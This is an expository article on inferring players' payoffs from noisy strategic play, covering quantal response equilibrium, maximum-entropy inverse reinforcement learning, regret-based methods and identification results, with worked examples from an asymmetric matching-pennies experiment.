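# Inferring a person's payoffs from noisy strategic play with maximum-entropy inverse game theory

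## Quantal response, maximum entropy and the problem of inferring payoffs from play

Inverse game theory uses people's moves in a game to infer what each outcome is worth to them. Ordinary game theory starts with those values and predicts the moves. Suppose an observer who knows the rules watches someone play the same simple game a few hundred times and counts how often the person picks each action. The inverse problem is to infer from these counts what each outcome is worth to that person.

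Inferring payoffs from play is harder because people sometimes choose a worse action over a better one, through inattention, miscalculation or a passing whim. Quantal response and maximum-entropy methods account for this by assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. An observer who uses such a method has to decide how much of the tally of choices reflects what the person wants and how much reflects mistakes.

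### Games and Nash equilibrium

A normal-form game has a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to the player, which may differ from the money an experimenter pays. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities of the other players' actions.

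In 1995 the economist Jack Ochs published a laboratory experiment on a lopsided version of matching pennies, and that game will serve as the example here. Row and Column each choose Heads or Tails. Row wins if the choices match and Column wins if they differ, but a match on Heads pays Row four times as much as a match on Tails. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial on fitting models to such data, gives the payoffs in US cents of 1982 (Row's first, then Column's):

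| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Heads | 1.1141, 0 | 0, 1.1141 |
| Row plays Tails | 0, 1.1141 | 0.2785, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's mixed strategy earns the highest expected payoff against the others' mixed strategies. Neither player can settle on one action, because the other would exploit it. Row will mix only if Heads and Tails have the same expected payoff. If Column plays Heads with probability q, then 1.1141q = 0.2785(1 − q), so q = 0.2. Column must be indifferent too, so Row plays Heads with probability exactly one half.

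Row's large prize for matching on Heads therefore changes Column's behaviour but not Row's. An observer who assumed Nash play could infer Row's payoffs only from Column's choices, not from Row's own.

Real players do respond to their own prizes. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, report that in games of this kind Row players tend to choose the action with the large prize more than half the time. Nash equilibrium also fails more generally. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared models on ten published data sets of two-player games and found that Nash equilibrium predicted human play less well than models that allow for errors or limited reasoning.

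### Quantal response equilibrium

In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) replaced exact best responses with noisy ones. Player i's action j has expected payoff $\bar u_{ij}$, but the player acts on $\bar u_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$, where $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random error with mean zero, and chooses the action with the highest sum. Because the errors change from one occasion to the next, the choices do too. The quantal response function gives the probability that the player chooses each action.

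A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of mixed strategies, one per player, in which each player quantally responds to the others' actual choice probabilities. Players make mistakes, but they correctly anticipate how often the others will make them. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists.

To get numbers out of the definition, someone has to choose the error distribution, meaning the probability law of ε. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, observed that every application they knew of drew the errors independently from one and the same distribution for all of a player's actions. Most used the extreme value distribution, which yields the logit response:

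$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\lambda \bar u_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda \bar u_{ik})}$$

The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the player picks every action equally often, regardless of the payoffs. As λ grows, the choices concentrate on the best response, and the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. Some papers use the temperature τ = 1/λ instead. With only two actions, the log odds of choosing one over the other equal λ times the difference in their expected payoffs. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs therefore doesn't affect the choice probabilities, but multiplying the payoffs by a constant does, as Wright and Leyton-Brown point out.

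If λ = 1 in the pennies game and each player starts by expecting the other to toss a fair coin, Heads is worth 0.557 to Row and Tails 0.139. The logit formula converts this gap of 0.418 into a 60.3% chance that Row plays Heads. Column responds to this by playing Heads only 44.3% of the time. Heads is then slightly less attractive to Row, who plays it 58.4% of the time. The adjustments keep shrinking, and the probabilities of Heads converge to 58.7% for Row and 45.2% for Column.

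Stepping back and forth like this happens to work here, but Turocy warns against it as a way of fitting the model. The game-theory software Gambit instead traces the curve of equilibria upwards from λ = 0. Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* supplies these values for the same game:

| Precision λ | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.452 |
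| 2 | 0.618 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.314 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.200 |

Row's frequency rises and then falls as λ increases, so almost every frequency occurs at two values of λ. Even an observer who knew every payoff could not recover λ from Row's choices alone, but would also need Column's choices to tell which of the two values is correct.

In the first 16 rounds of Ochs's experiment, Row players chose Heads 52.7% of the time and Column players 36.6%. The best-fitting logit equilibrium has λ of about 1.85 and predicts 61.6% and 38.3%. The prediction is roughly right for Column, and for Row it is correctly above 50% but much too high.

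Turocy repeats the fit for later blocks of the same experiment. The estimate of λ is 1.57 for rounds 17 to 32 and 3.31 for rounds 33 to 48. In the last four rounds, Row players chose Heads only 45.5% of the time. No logit equilibrium of this game puts Row below one half, and the estimate of λ goes to infinity. Play depends only on the product of λ and the payoffs, so an observer who had fixed λ at 1.85 and inferred payoffs from rounds 33 to 48 would have concluded that the stakes had risen by nearly 80%, even though the money payoffs never changed.

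### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists came to the backward problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward (the field's word for payoff) as possible. The programmer normally supplies the reward, but for many tasks this is hard. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where engineers often spend a great deal of effort adjusting the reward until maximising it produces the behaviour they want.

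It may be easier to watch a good driver and infer the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents this approach as a step towards machines that can learn from people in tasks where the right answer is partly subjective.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, there may also be no sensible reward under which everything they did was optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by modelling a probability distribution over whole courses of action, such as a driver's possible routes across a city. They describe each route by its features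 (miles of interstate, number of left turns) and take its reward to be a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ. The model must reproduce the average features of the routes that drivers actually took.

Many distributions over routes match the observed averages, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the selected distribution favours no route beyond what the averages require. The resulting probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ · features), so equally rewarding routes are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

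Ziebart and colleagues guarantee that once the learner's average features match the demonstrator's, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, whatever the true weights are. This holds because if reward is a weighted sum of features, equal averages earn equal reward under any weights. For the same reason, the guarantee covers only imitation and does not show that the fitted weights are the demonstrator's, though it is easy to misread it that way.

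The noise model, meaning the full assumption about how a person departs from maximising, also specifies whether the exponential formula applies to whole courses of action or to each choice along the way. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. Earlier models applied the formula separately at each junction, so they give one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others. An observer who used the wrong model would mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference. The two approaches agree in a game with a single simultaneous move, because each course of action is then just one action.

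### Why maximum entropy gives the logit formula

In a game, other people can respond to the player's choices, whereas a road network does not respond to the driver's. Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, applied the entropy argument to games. In this problem, an observer knows the mixed strategies of all players but one, and the expected payoff E that the remaining player achieves. The observer wants the estimate of that player's mixed strategy that assumes the least beyond this information.

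Let action j have expected payoff $\bar u_j$ against the others. The observer maximises entropy subject to two constraints: the probabilities sum to one, and the average payoff is E. With a multiplier for each constraint, the quantity to maximise is

$$-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j + \lambda\Big(\sum_j p_j \bar u_j - E\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_j p_j - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_j$ to zero gives

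$$-\ln p_j - 1 + \lambda \bar u_j + \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_j = e^{\mu-1}\, e^{\lambda \bar u_j}.$$

The factor $e^{\mu-1}$ is the same for every action, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes it. This gives the logit response, with the precision λ as the multiplier on the payoff constraint. Applying this to every player at once gives a logit QRE. With one constraint per feature instead of a single payoff constraint, the multipliers become the weights θ of Ziebart and colleagues. Their formula has no separate λ because the weights include it.

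A small case shows how much work the entropy assumption does. Let three actions have expected payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and let the player average 1.4. The player might choose the worst action 30% of the time and the best 70%, and never touch the middle one. Or they might never choose the worst, and split 60 to 40 between the middle and the best. Both average 1.4. Maximum entropy selects about 15%, 29% and 55%, which is the logit response with λ = 0.64. (With two actions there is nothing to select, since the average already fixes the probabilities.)

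So the derivation concerns the observer's ignorance. It identifies the estimate that adds the least to the stated facts, and it gives no reason to think that human errors follow an exponential curve. Wolpert also offers a reading in which the formula describes the player. If the randomness of the player's choices is fixed, and the player does as well as possible given that much randomness, the same probabilities result. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses a closely related model, a two-player zero-sum game in which each player values both the payoff and the entropy of their own strategy, with entropy weighted by τ. The QRE is the game's unique solution. Read this way, the formula makes a substantive claim about how people behave, and that claim could be false.

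### Payoffs, noise and beliefs

Now run the pennies game backwards. The observer sees Row play Heads 58.7% of the time and Column 45.2%. Let a be the worth to Row of a match on Heads and b the worth of a match on Tails, with a mismatch worth nothing. Let r be the probability that Row believes Column will play Heads. If Row's errors are logit, then

$$\ln\frac{0.587}{0.413} = \lambda\,\big[\,r\,a - (1-r)\,b\,\big].$$

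The left side is about 0.351, and it is the only thing the observer has measured about Row. The right side contains the payoffs, the noise and the beliefs, all of which are unknown.

If the observer knows that λ = 1 and Row's beliefs are correct, then r = 0.452. The true payoffs (1.114 for Heads, 0.279 for Tails) satisfy the equation, but so do 0.776 and 0, or 1.990 and 1. If the observer instead knows the true payoffs, but Row wrongly believes that Column tosses a fair coin, a precision of 0.84 produces the same 58.7%. An observer who assumed correct beliefs would then overestimate Row's precision. QRE excludes this possibility by assuming that beliefs equal the true frequencies.

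Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identified if the data would only narrow it to a set. Row's payoffs here are partially identified. A million more rounds against the same Column would give a more precise estimate of the 58.7% but still leave a whole line of possible payoff pairs.

A change in Column's play would help distinguish the three payoff pairs. If Column switched to playing Heads 20% of the time and Row noticed, the true pair predicts that Row would play Heads 50% of the time, the pair with 0 predicts 54% and the pair with 1 predicts 40%. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives the general requirement for zero-sum games whose payoffs are weighted sums of features. Equilibrium play supplies a fixed number of linear equations, which determine the weights only if enough of them are independent.

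The hardest part is deciding what the error term ε stands for. Haile and colleagues list two economic interpretations. ε might be a mistake the player makes in working out what an action is worth, or it might be something the player cares about that the model leaves out. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) showed in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* that QRE is equivalent to a game in which the payoffs are perturbed. A player who misjudges fixed payoffs can therefore have the same choice frequencies as one who never makes mistakes but whose tastes vary from round to round.

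In practice, QRE separates preference from error by assuming that the errors on different actions are independent and have the same distribution. Under this assumption, a player who expects equal payoffs from Heads and Tails must choose each half the time. If the player chooses Heads 60% of the time instead, the model has to attribute the excess to a higher payoff from Heads, even if the cause is a habit the player would not endorse. Dropping the assumption does not solve this problem, because QRE with unrestricted errors can fit any behaviour.

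Distinguishing a person's mistakes from their preferences matters little for predicting more of the same play, but it matters a good deal to researchers who want machines to learn what people prefer and act on it in new situations. A machine that confuses the two will either repeat the person's mistakes on their behalf or correct choices they meant to make.

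## How maximum-entropy methods estimate payoffs from observed games

In the pennies game, Row's choices gave the observer a single equation in which payoffs, precision and beliefs were all unknown. Estimating the payoffs therefore requires further assumptions. The observer can reduce the number of unknown payoffs by describing outcomes with a few features, set the precision to a convenient value, or assume that players know how often the others choose each action. Researchers in machine learning and economics have made different assumptions, including about whether players choose independently or in a coordinated way.

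### Regret and correlated equilibrium

Ziebart and colleagues judged a driver's route by its reward. In a game, the reward from an action depends on what the other players do, so in *Computational Rationalization* (2011), Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell judged play by regret instead. Regret is how much a player would have gained by acting differently if everyone else had acted the same.

As in Ziebart and colleagues' model, a player's payoff u is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights w that are normally the same for every player. A deviation f is a rule such as "whenever you were going to play Tails, play Heads". If σ(a) is the probability of outcome a, player i's expected regret for the deviation is

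$$r_f(\sigma \mid w) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[\,u_i(f(a)\mid w) - u_i(a\mid w)\,\big],$$

where f(a) is the outcome after player i follows the rule. The regret of σ is the largest such value over all players and deviations.

In the pennies game at λ = 1, Row plays Heads 58.7% of the time and Column plays Heads 45.2% of the time. Heads is then worth 0.351 cents more to Row than Tails. Row plays Tails in 41.3% of rounds, so switching those rounds to Heads would gain Row 0.145 cents a round, averaged over all rounds. Column's best switch would gain 0.088 cents a round. The regret of this play is the larger of the two gains, 0.145 cents.

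A correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution σ with no positive regret. The players' choices need not be independent, because a shared signal may coordinate them. A version of the game Chicken that Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, uses as a test case makes a good example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
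| Down | 1, 14 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a traffic light recommends either Up and Right or Down and Left, with equal probability. Neither player can gain by disobeying. If the light recommends Up, for instance, the row player earns 6 by obeying and 2 by switching.

No pair of independent strategies produces this pattern. An observer who tallied each player separately would see two people splitting their choices evenly. The best-fitting logit QRE for those tallies has λ = 0, which would mean that the players ignore their payoffs, even though they respond to them perfectly. Real players rarely have a traffic light, but simple learning rules can lead them to correlated play through repetition alone, as Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) point out in an extended version of their paper with the same title.

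### The maximum-entropy programme

The observer sees a sample of outcomes, with frequencies $\tilde\sigma$, and wants a prediction $\hat\sigma$ that has no more regret than the observed play. Since the players' weights $w$ are unknown, Waugh and colleagues require this to hold for every possible $w$. If it failed for some $w$, and that $w$ were the players' own, they would prefer their actual play to the prediction.

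Checking every w directly is impractical, but an equivalent condition is linear. Let $r_f(\sigma)$ now stand for a vector that holds the regret for deviation f feature by feature, before any weights enter. For each deviation, the prediction's vector must be a weighted average of the vectors in the data:

$$r_f(\hat\sigma) = \sum_g \eta_f(g)\, r_g(\tilde\sigma), \qquad \eta_f(g)\ge 0,\quad \sum_g \eta_f(g)=1.$$

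This condition is sufficient because any w turns each vector into a number, and an average of numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. Waugh and colleagues also prove the converse. They call the set of predictions that satisfy the condition the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope. The observed frequencies always belong to this set, usually along with infinitely many other distributions, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy.

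The derivation follows the same lines as the one for the logit response. Attach to each deviation a vector of multipliers $\theta_f$, with one entry per feature, and attach μ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat\sigma(a)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln\hat\sigma(a) - 1 - \sum_f \theta_f\cdot r_f(a) + \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_f \theta_f\cdot r_f(a)\Big).$$

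Here $r_f(a)$ is the vector of regret features at the single outcome a, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. An outcome's probability falls exponentially with how much the players would regret it, as measured by θ. The formula gives probabilities for whole outcomes rather than for one player's actions, and these generally do not split into a separate strategy for each player. As in Ziebart and colleagues' formula, the multipliers absorb λ.

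### Why the weights are not payoffs

Waugh and colleagues prove that their prediction has the smallest worst-case log-loss among all distributions that meet the regret requirement. Log-loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model assigned to what happened, so lower is better. They also show that the method needs relatively little data, because the number of observations needed to estimate the regrets well grows only with the logarithm of the number of deviations and features.

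Both results concern behaviour. As with Ziebart and colleagues' guarantee, a prediction that is acceptable under every w can't be used to infer which w the players have.

The multipliers look like payoff weights, and Waugh and colleagues interpret them that way in the 2011 version. But the fit produces one vector of weights per deviation, whereas a player has only one set of payoffs. They average the vectors, giving larger ones more influence, and call the result a natural estimate of w. They do not prove that it approaches the true weights as data accumulate. When they use the method to predict a new game, the estimate also depends on a constant C, set by the analyst, that caps the total size of the weights. They advise making C at least as large as the true weights, which requires some idea of how large those weights are.

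In the pennies game, a fitted weight can have the opposite sign from the true payoff. Suppose Row's features are a match on Heads and a match on Tails, and only Row's two possible switches are considered. If the regret features for each switch must equal their observed values, as in a stricter variant from the 2013 version, the fitted model reproduces the observed play exactly. But for the switch from Heads to Tails, the weights on the two kinds of match must add up to Column's log odds of playing Heads, which are ln(0.452/0.548), or about −0.19. At least one of these weights is therefore negative, even though Row's true payoffs from both kinds of match are positive.

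Waugh and colleagues themselves seem to have become more cautious about claiming to recover a reward function. The 2011 abstract lists this among the method's achievements. The 2013 abstract leaves it out, and the article describes its aim as recovering behaviour, "the only observable quantity".

The experiments by Waugh and colleagues also measure prediction. In a simulated rush hour, seven drivers each choose among four routes, which gives over 16,000 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while a simple table of frequencies needed about 10,000 to overtake it. The fitted model also predicted play in changed games. When a new highway was added, its log-loss was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for logistic regression, about 2.7 for the drivers' true distribution and 6.8 for uniform guessing. Waugh and colleagues chose the drivers' payoff weights themselves,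 so they could have compared the fitted weights with the true ones, but they report only log-loss.

The 2013 version adds human data. Students in groups of four repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. The method used the game's true expected payoff as its only feature and predicted their choices better than logistic regression at every sample size. This is decent evidence that the regret terms capture something strategic, but it can't show that the method recovers payoffs, because the payoff was an input.

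### Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Each step of this fitting procedure runs through every joint outcome, which is impractical for games with long sequences of moves. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) presents a method for Markov games, in which players act over many steps and their actions affect the next situation, or state, they face. The method represents rewards with a flexible function that has adjustable parameters, so it doesn't need a list of features with a weight for each.

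Maximum-likelihood estimation cannot use a QRE directly, because a QRE is the solution to a set of equations and does not come with a formula for the probability of joint play. The logistic stochastic best response equilibrium is used instead. In this model, players take turns redrawing their actions with the logit formula, given the others' current actions, and this continues indefinitely. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. In a Markov game, the construction starts at the last step and works backwards, so that each action's value includes what it leads to.

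Here each player responds to the others' actual actions, rather than to their probabilities as in a QRE. In the pennies game at λ = 1, each player's own frequencies are nearly the same as under the QRE, with Row playing Heads 57.9% of the time and Column 46.0%. But both players choose Heads in 14% of rounds if Column redraws last and in 35% if Row does, compared with 27% under the QRE. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the players' responses need not be consistent with a single joint distribution. They are consistent when all players share the same reward.

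To estimate the reward, Yu and colleagues replace the joint likelihood with a pseudolikelihood. This is the product, over players, of the probability of each player's action given the others' actual actions:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s).$$

Each factor of the pseudolikelihood is a tractable logit formula. If the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium of this kind, the pseudolikelihood estimate approaches the full maximum-likelihood estimate as the number of demonstrations grows.

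The pseudolikelihood treats each player as responding to the other's actual move, which people can't do when they move simultaneously. Suppose Row and Column play the logit QRE of the pennies game independently, and an observer fits the pseudolikelihood with λ = 1. Row plays Heads 58.7% of the time whatever Column does, so the observer's fit gives Row a payoff of 0.351 for a match on Heads and −0.351 for a match on Tails. The true values are 1.114 and 0.279, and even unlimited data would not correct the error.

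Even the pseudolikelihood requires a sum over all possible courses of play, so the practical algorithm uses a discriminator, which is a classifier that learns to tell the demonstrators' actions from an imitator's. For player i it has the form

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i)+q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the imitator takes the action and $f_i$ is the function to learn. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the imitator. Once the imitator is perfect, the classifier can do no better than $D_i = 1/2$, so $\exp(f_i) = q_i$ and $f_i$ equals the log probability of the demonstrator's action. In the logit model this measures how good the action is relative to the alternatives in that state.

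The quantity $f_i$ still mixes the immediate reward with the value of future positions. This ambiguity is familiar, because giving a player a bonus on entering a state and taking it back on leaving does not change which behaviour is best. Yu and colleagues therefore write $f_i$ as $g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The $h_i$ terms are meant to absorb the bonuses, and $g_i$ is the reward estimate.

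They set λ to 1 "without loss of generality". This is fair for imitation, since rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing λ, but not for comparing people, because a careful player with small stakes and a careless player with large ones would receive the same reward function. The theory allows players' actions to be correlated, but the algorithm's imitators choose based only on the state, so their actions are independent given the state.

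Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents trained on known rewards, using 200 episodes of 50 steps each. The Pearson correlation between estimated and true rewards was 0.88 when three agents cooperated to reach three landmarks, and 0.85 when a speaker guided a listener. In a competitive game of keep-away it averaged 0.69. An earlier imitation method scored 0.56, 0.61 and 0.45 on the same tasks. This was real progress on large games in 2019. But a high correlation does not show that the estimates have the right scale, and the tests did not include human error because the agents were trained to maximise reward.

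### Work from 2025 and 2026, and mean-field games

Some later work returned to smaller games to get firmer answers. For example, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* uses linear equations for zero-sum games in which players choose independently. Virk and colleagues fix the reward's overall size, then estimate the temperature and the reward jointly.

Other researchers have studied mean-field games, which model populations so large that no individual affects the whole. Each player responds to the distribution of states across the population, such as how far malware has spread through a network. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) trace inverse methods for these games back to 2018. The earliest method they describe treated a cooperative population as a single decision-maker, so it required everyone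 to share a reward. Methods for competing players followed in 2022 and 2023. Work in 2025 covered players who discount future rewards, and Alkır and colleagues cover players who care about their long-run average reward.

The method looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy, meaning that each action may depend on the past but not on the future. The policy must keep the population distribution at its observed value and match the demonstrators' long-run average features. Fixing the population distribution reduces the game to a decision problem for one representative player. The solution again has an exponential form. Players choose independently given their own states, and there is no separate precision parameter.

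Alkır and colleagues state that their goal is to recover a policy, and they recover the reward only implicitly. They assume that the demonstrators are in an exact equilibrium, where everyone maximises without error, so the randomness in the fitted policy comes from the observer's selection rule and does not describe anyone's mistakes. Under a condition on the features and the dynamics, the fitted multipliers are unique, apart from constants that don't affect behaviour. They may still differ from the demonstrators' payoff weights, because the fitted policy gives every action some probability and an exact maximiser may not. The numerical examples therefore compare policies.

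### Solving for the quantal response equilibrium

Economists usually fit the QRE itself by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. In this model, players choose independently and λ is an explicit parameter. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, compare two ways of fitting the model by maximum likelihood. They focus on estimating λ when the payoffs are known, but an observer can add unknown payoff parameters θ to the same search.

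The more thorough way is to solve for the equilibrium at every parameter value:

1. Guess the payoff parameters θ and the precision λ.
2. Solve the logit equations for all players together, which gives the choice probabilities $\pi_{ij}(\lambda,\theta)$.
3. Compute the log-likelihood $\sum_i\sum_j n_{ij}\ln\pi_{ij}(\lambda,\theta)$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times player i chose action j.
4. Adjust the guess and repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

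Play depends only on the product of λ and the payoffs, so the observer must also fix either λ or the size of one payoff.

The main drawback is computing time. Tracing the curve of equilibria requires calculating how each strategy affects the expected payoff of every other strategy, and this takes up most of the running time. The calculation is trivial for a two-by-two game but can be slow for games with many strategies or with private information.

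A subtler problem is that the analyst can miss some of a game's equilibria. The Chicken game has three logit equilibria at λ = 1.5. One is on the branch that starts from random play, which software can follow easily. The other two are on a separate branch, which the usual tracing method can reach only from a point already known to be on it. In a complicated game, the analyst may not know that such a branch exists.

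Bland uses made-up data to show how estimation can go wrong. The row player chooses Up in 25 of 100 decisions, and the column player chooses Left in 90 of 100. Bland ran a standard sampling algorithm four times from different starting points. Three runs settled near λ = 0.43, but the fourth got stuck on the wrong branch, with λ = 3.17 and a predicted 90% chance that the row player chooses Up. An observer who had fixed λ and estimated the stakes instead would have found them about seven times larger on the wrong branch. A careful analyst would catch this error, because the stuck run had a far lower likelihood and standard diagnostics flagged the disagreement between runs. All the runs reached the right branch when Bland used a sampler that shares information about their positions.

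One remedy is to consider only payoffs that guarantee a single equilibrium. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a condition on the players' cost matrices that ensures this. They then calculate how the equilibrium moves as the costs change and adjust the costs step by step. The procedure guarantees only a local optimum, and it takes the noise level as given (their λ is a temperature). In their examples, the goal is to find tolls and subsidies that would produce desirable behaviour, so any costs that achieve this will do. An observer trying to infer real players' payoffs would be imposing the condition only to simplify the calculation, without evidence that their payoffs satisfy it.

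### Plugging in observed frequencies

The observer can avoid solving for the equilibrium by using the observed frequencies in place of players' beliefs, since QRE assumes those beliefs are correct. The observer calculates each action's expected payoff against the opponents' observed frequencies, treats these payoffs as fixed, and fits the logit formula to each player's choices, which turns the game into a set of separate decision problems. Alkır and colleagues do much the same when they hold the population at its observed distribution. Bland and Turocy prove that when the payoffs are known, the estimate is unique unless the best fit is purely random play, so the search cannot get stuck on a wrong branch.

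They also warn that discarding the strategic structure can cause problems. The two approaches agree when the data lie exactly on a logit equilibrium, but real data seldom fit one exactly. For the first 16 rounds of Ochs's experiment, solving for the equilibrium gave a λ of about 1.85, while plugging in the observed frequencies gives about 1.0 from the same choices and money payoffs. Bland and Turocy find that the gap can be large enough to mislead in games like this one, where players randomise in equilibrium. In *Application*, Bland reports having used the shortcut in an earlier study but now solves for the equilibrium.

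The attraction for inferring payoffs is that the shortcut can give a direct formula. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) uses it to find one hidden payoff when all the others are known. For the pennies game, let p and q be the observed frequencies of Heads for Row and Column. Rearranging Row's logit equation gives the worth of a match on Heads:

$$a = \frac{1}{q}\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-q)\,b\right].$$

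With the frequencies from those 16 rounds (p = 0.527 and q = 0.366) and the true value of b, the formula gives a prize of 0.64 cents at λ = 1.85 and 0.78 cents at λ = 1.0. The actual prize was 1.11 cents. The formula underestimates it because row players responded to the large prize less than the logit model predicts. The estimate also depends on the precision λ, which must be set separately. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* uses λ = 1.05, the value that best fits a set of earlier experimental games. This assumes that people are equally precise in all of them.

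Both likelihood approaches assume that players have correct beliefs, which is a strong assumption for people playing a game for the first time. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) uses observed frequencies as beliefs when it fits equilibrium models, but it also fits a cognitive hierarchy, in which players reason through only a limited number of steps about one another. The fitted distribution of steps then generates the beliefs. This requires more parameters, because the observer must estimate the hidden payoff together with the precision, the average number of steps, and two further parameters for players at the bottom of the hierarchy. Quantal-regret estimators also avoid the equilibrium assumption, but they do so by modelling players' regret over many rounds.

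## Proofs: what can be recovered when errors are logit

Suppose players' errors follow the logit model exactly, their beliefs about one another are correct, and the observer has watched for so long that the choice frequencies contain no sampling error. The observer still cannot recover some of the payoffs. Which ones depends mostly on what the observer knows beforehand and how much the opponent's behaviour varies.

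### Linear equations from log odds

The log-odds equation from the pennies game extends to any number of actions, because dividing one logit probability by another cancels their common denominator. Let Row have m actions and Column n, let $u(a,b)$ be Row's payoff when Row plays a and Column plays b, and let $p_a$ and $q_b$ be the frequencies of their actions. Then for each of Row's actions other than the first,

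$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_1} = \lambda\sum_b q_b\,\big[u(a,b)-u(1,b)\big].$$

The observer can measure the left side. The right side is a weighted sum of unknown payoffs, so for an observer who knows λ this is an ordinary linear equation. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* applies it to zero-sum games, in which Column's payoff is always the negative of Row's. Column's choices therefore supply further equations about the same matrix:

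$$\ln\frac{q_b}{q_1} = -\lambda\sum_a p_a\,\big[u(a,b)-u(a,1)\big].$$

Row's choices give m − 1 equations and Column's give n − 1, for a total of m + n − 2. The payoff matrix has mn entries, but adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the choice probabilities, so there are mn − 1 unknowns. A 10 × 10 game has 18 equations for 99 unknowns. Without the zero-sum assumption the problem is harder, because only Row's nine equations constrain Row's 99 unknowns.

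Observing more rounds of the same play doesn't close the gap. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) attributes the gap to the fact that payoffs depend on both players' actions, while each player chooses only their own. Row's choices therefore reveal only the average payoff of each action against Column's actual play. If one of Row's payoffs for an action rose and another fell, leaving this average unchanged, Row would behave exactly as before.

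Known features can make payoffs recoverable by reducing the number of unknowns. For example, suppose an attacker picks one of ten targets while a defender guards one of them. The attacker gains the target's value if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. This game has 100 outcomes but only ten unknown values. The attacker's choices give nine equations, one too few, but the defender's choices give nine more, which is normally enough to recover all ten values.

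*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* states the general condition for payoffs that are weighted sums of d known features. The equations form a matrix with one row per equation and one column per feature. The weights are identified if and only if this matrix has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. In the target game, the condition fails if all ten targets are equally valuable, because both players then choose evenly whatever the common value is.

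The observer can also use the eight spare equations in the target game to test the chosen features. If the attacker secretly gained something from guarded targets as well, ten values would generally not satisfy all 18 equations. An observer with exactly as many features as equations could not run this test, because even the wrong features would fit perfectly.

When the rank condition fails, the method returns a set of possible payoffs. More data shrink the estimated set towards the true set, which still contains infinitely many candidates. The set is bounded only because the observer assumes a maximum size for the weights, so its width in the undetermined directions reflects that assumption and provides no information about the players.

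Another remedy is to watch the same player face different opponents. Each of Row's actions other than the first has n unknown payoff gaps relative to the first, one for each of Column's actions. If Row's payoffs stay fixed while Column plays n linearly independent mixed strategies, the observer can solve for all of these gaps without any features.

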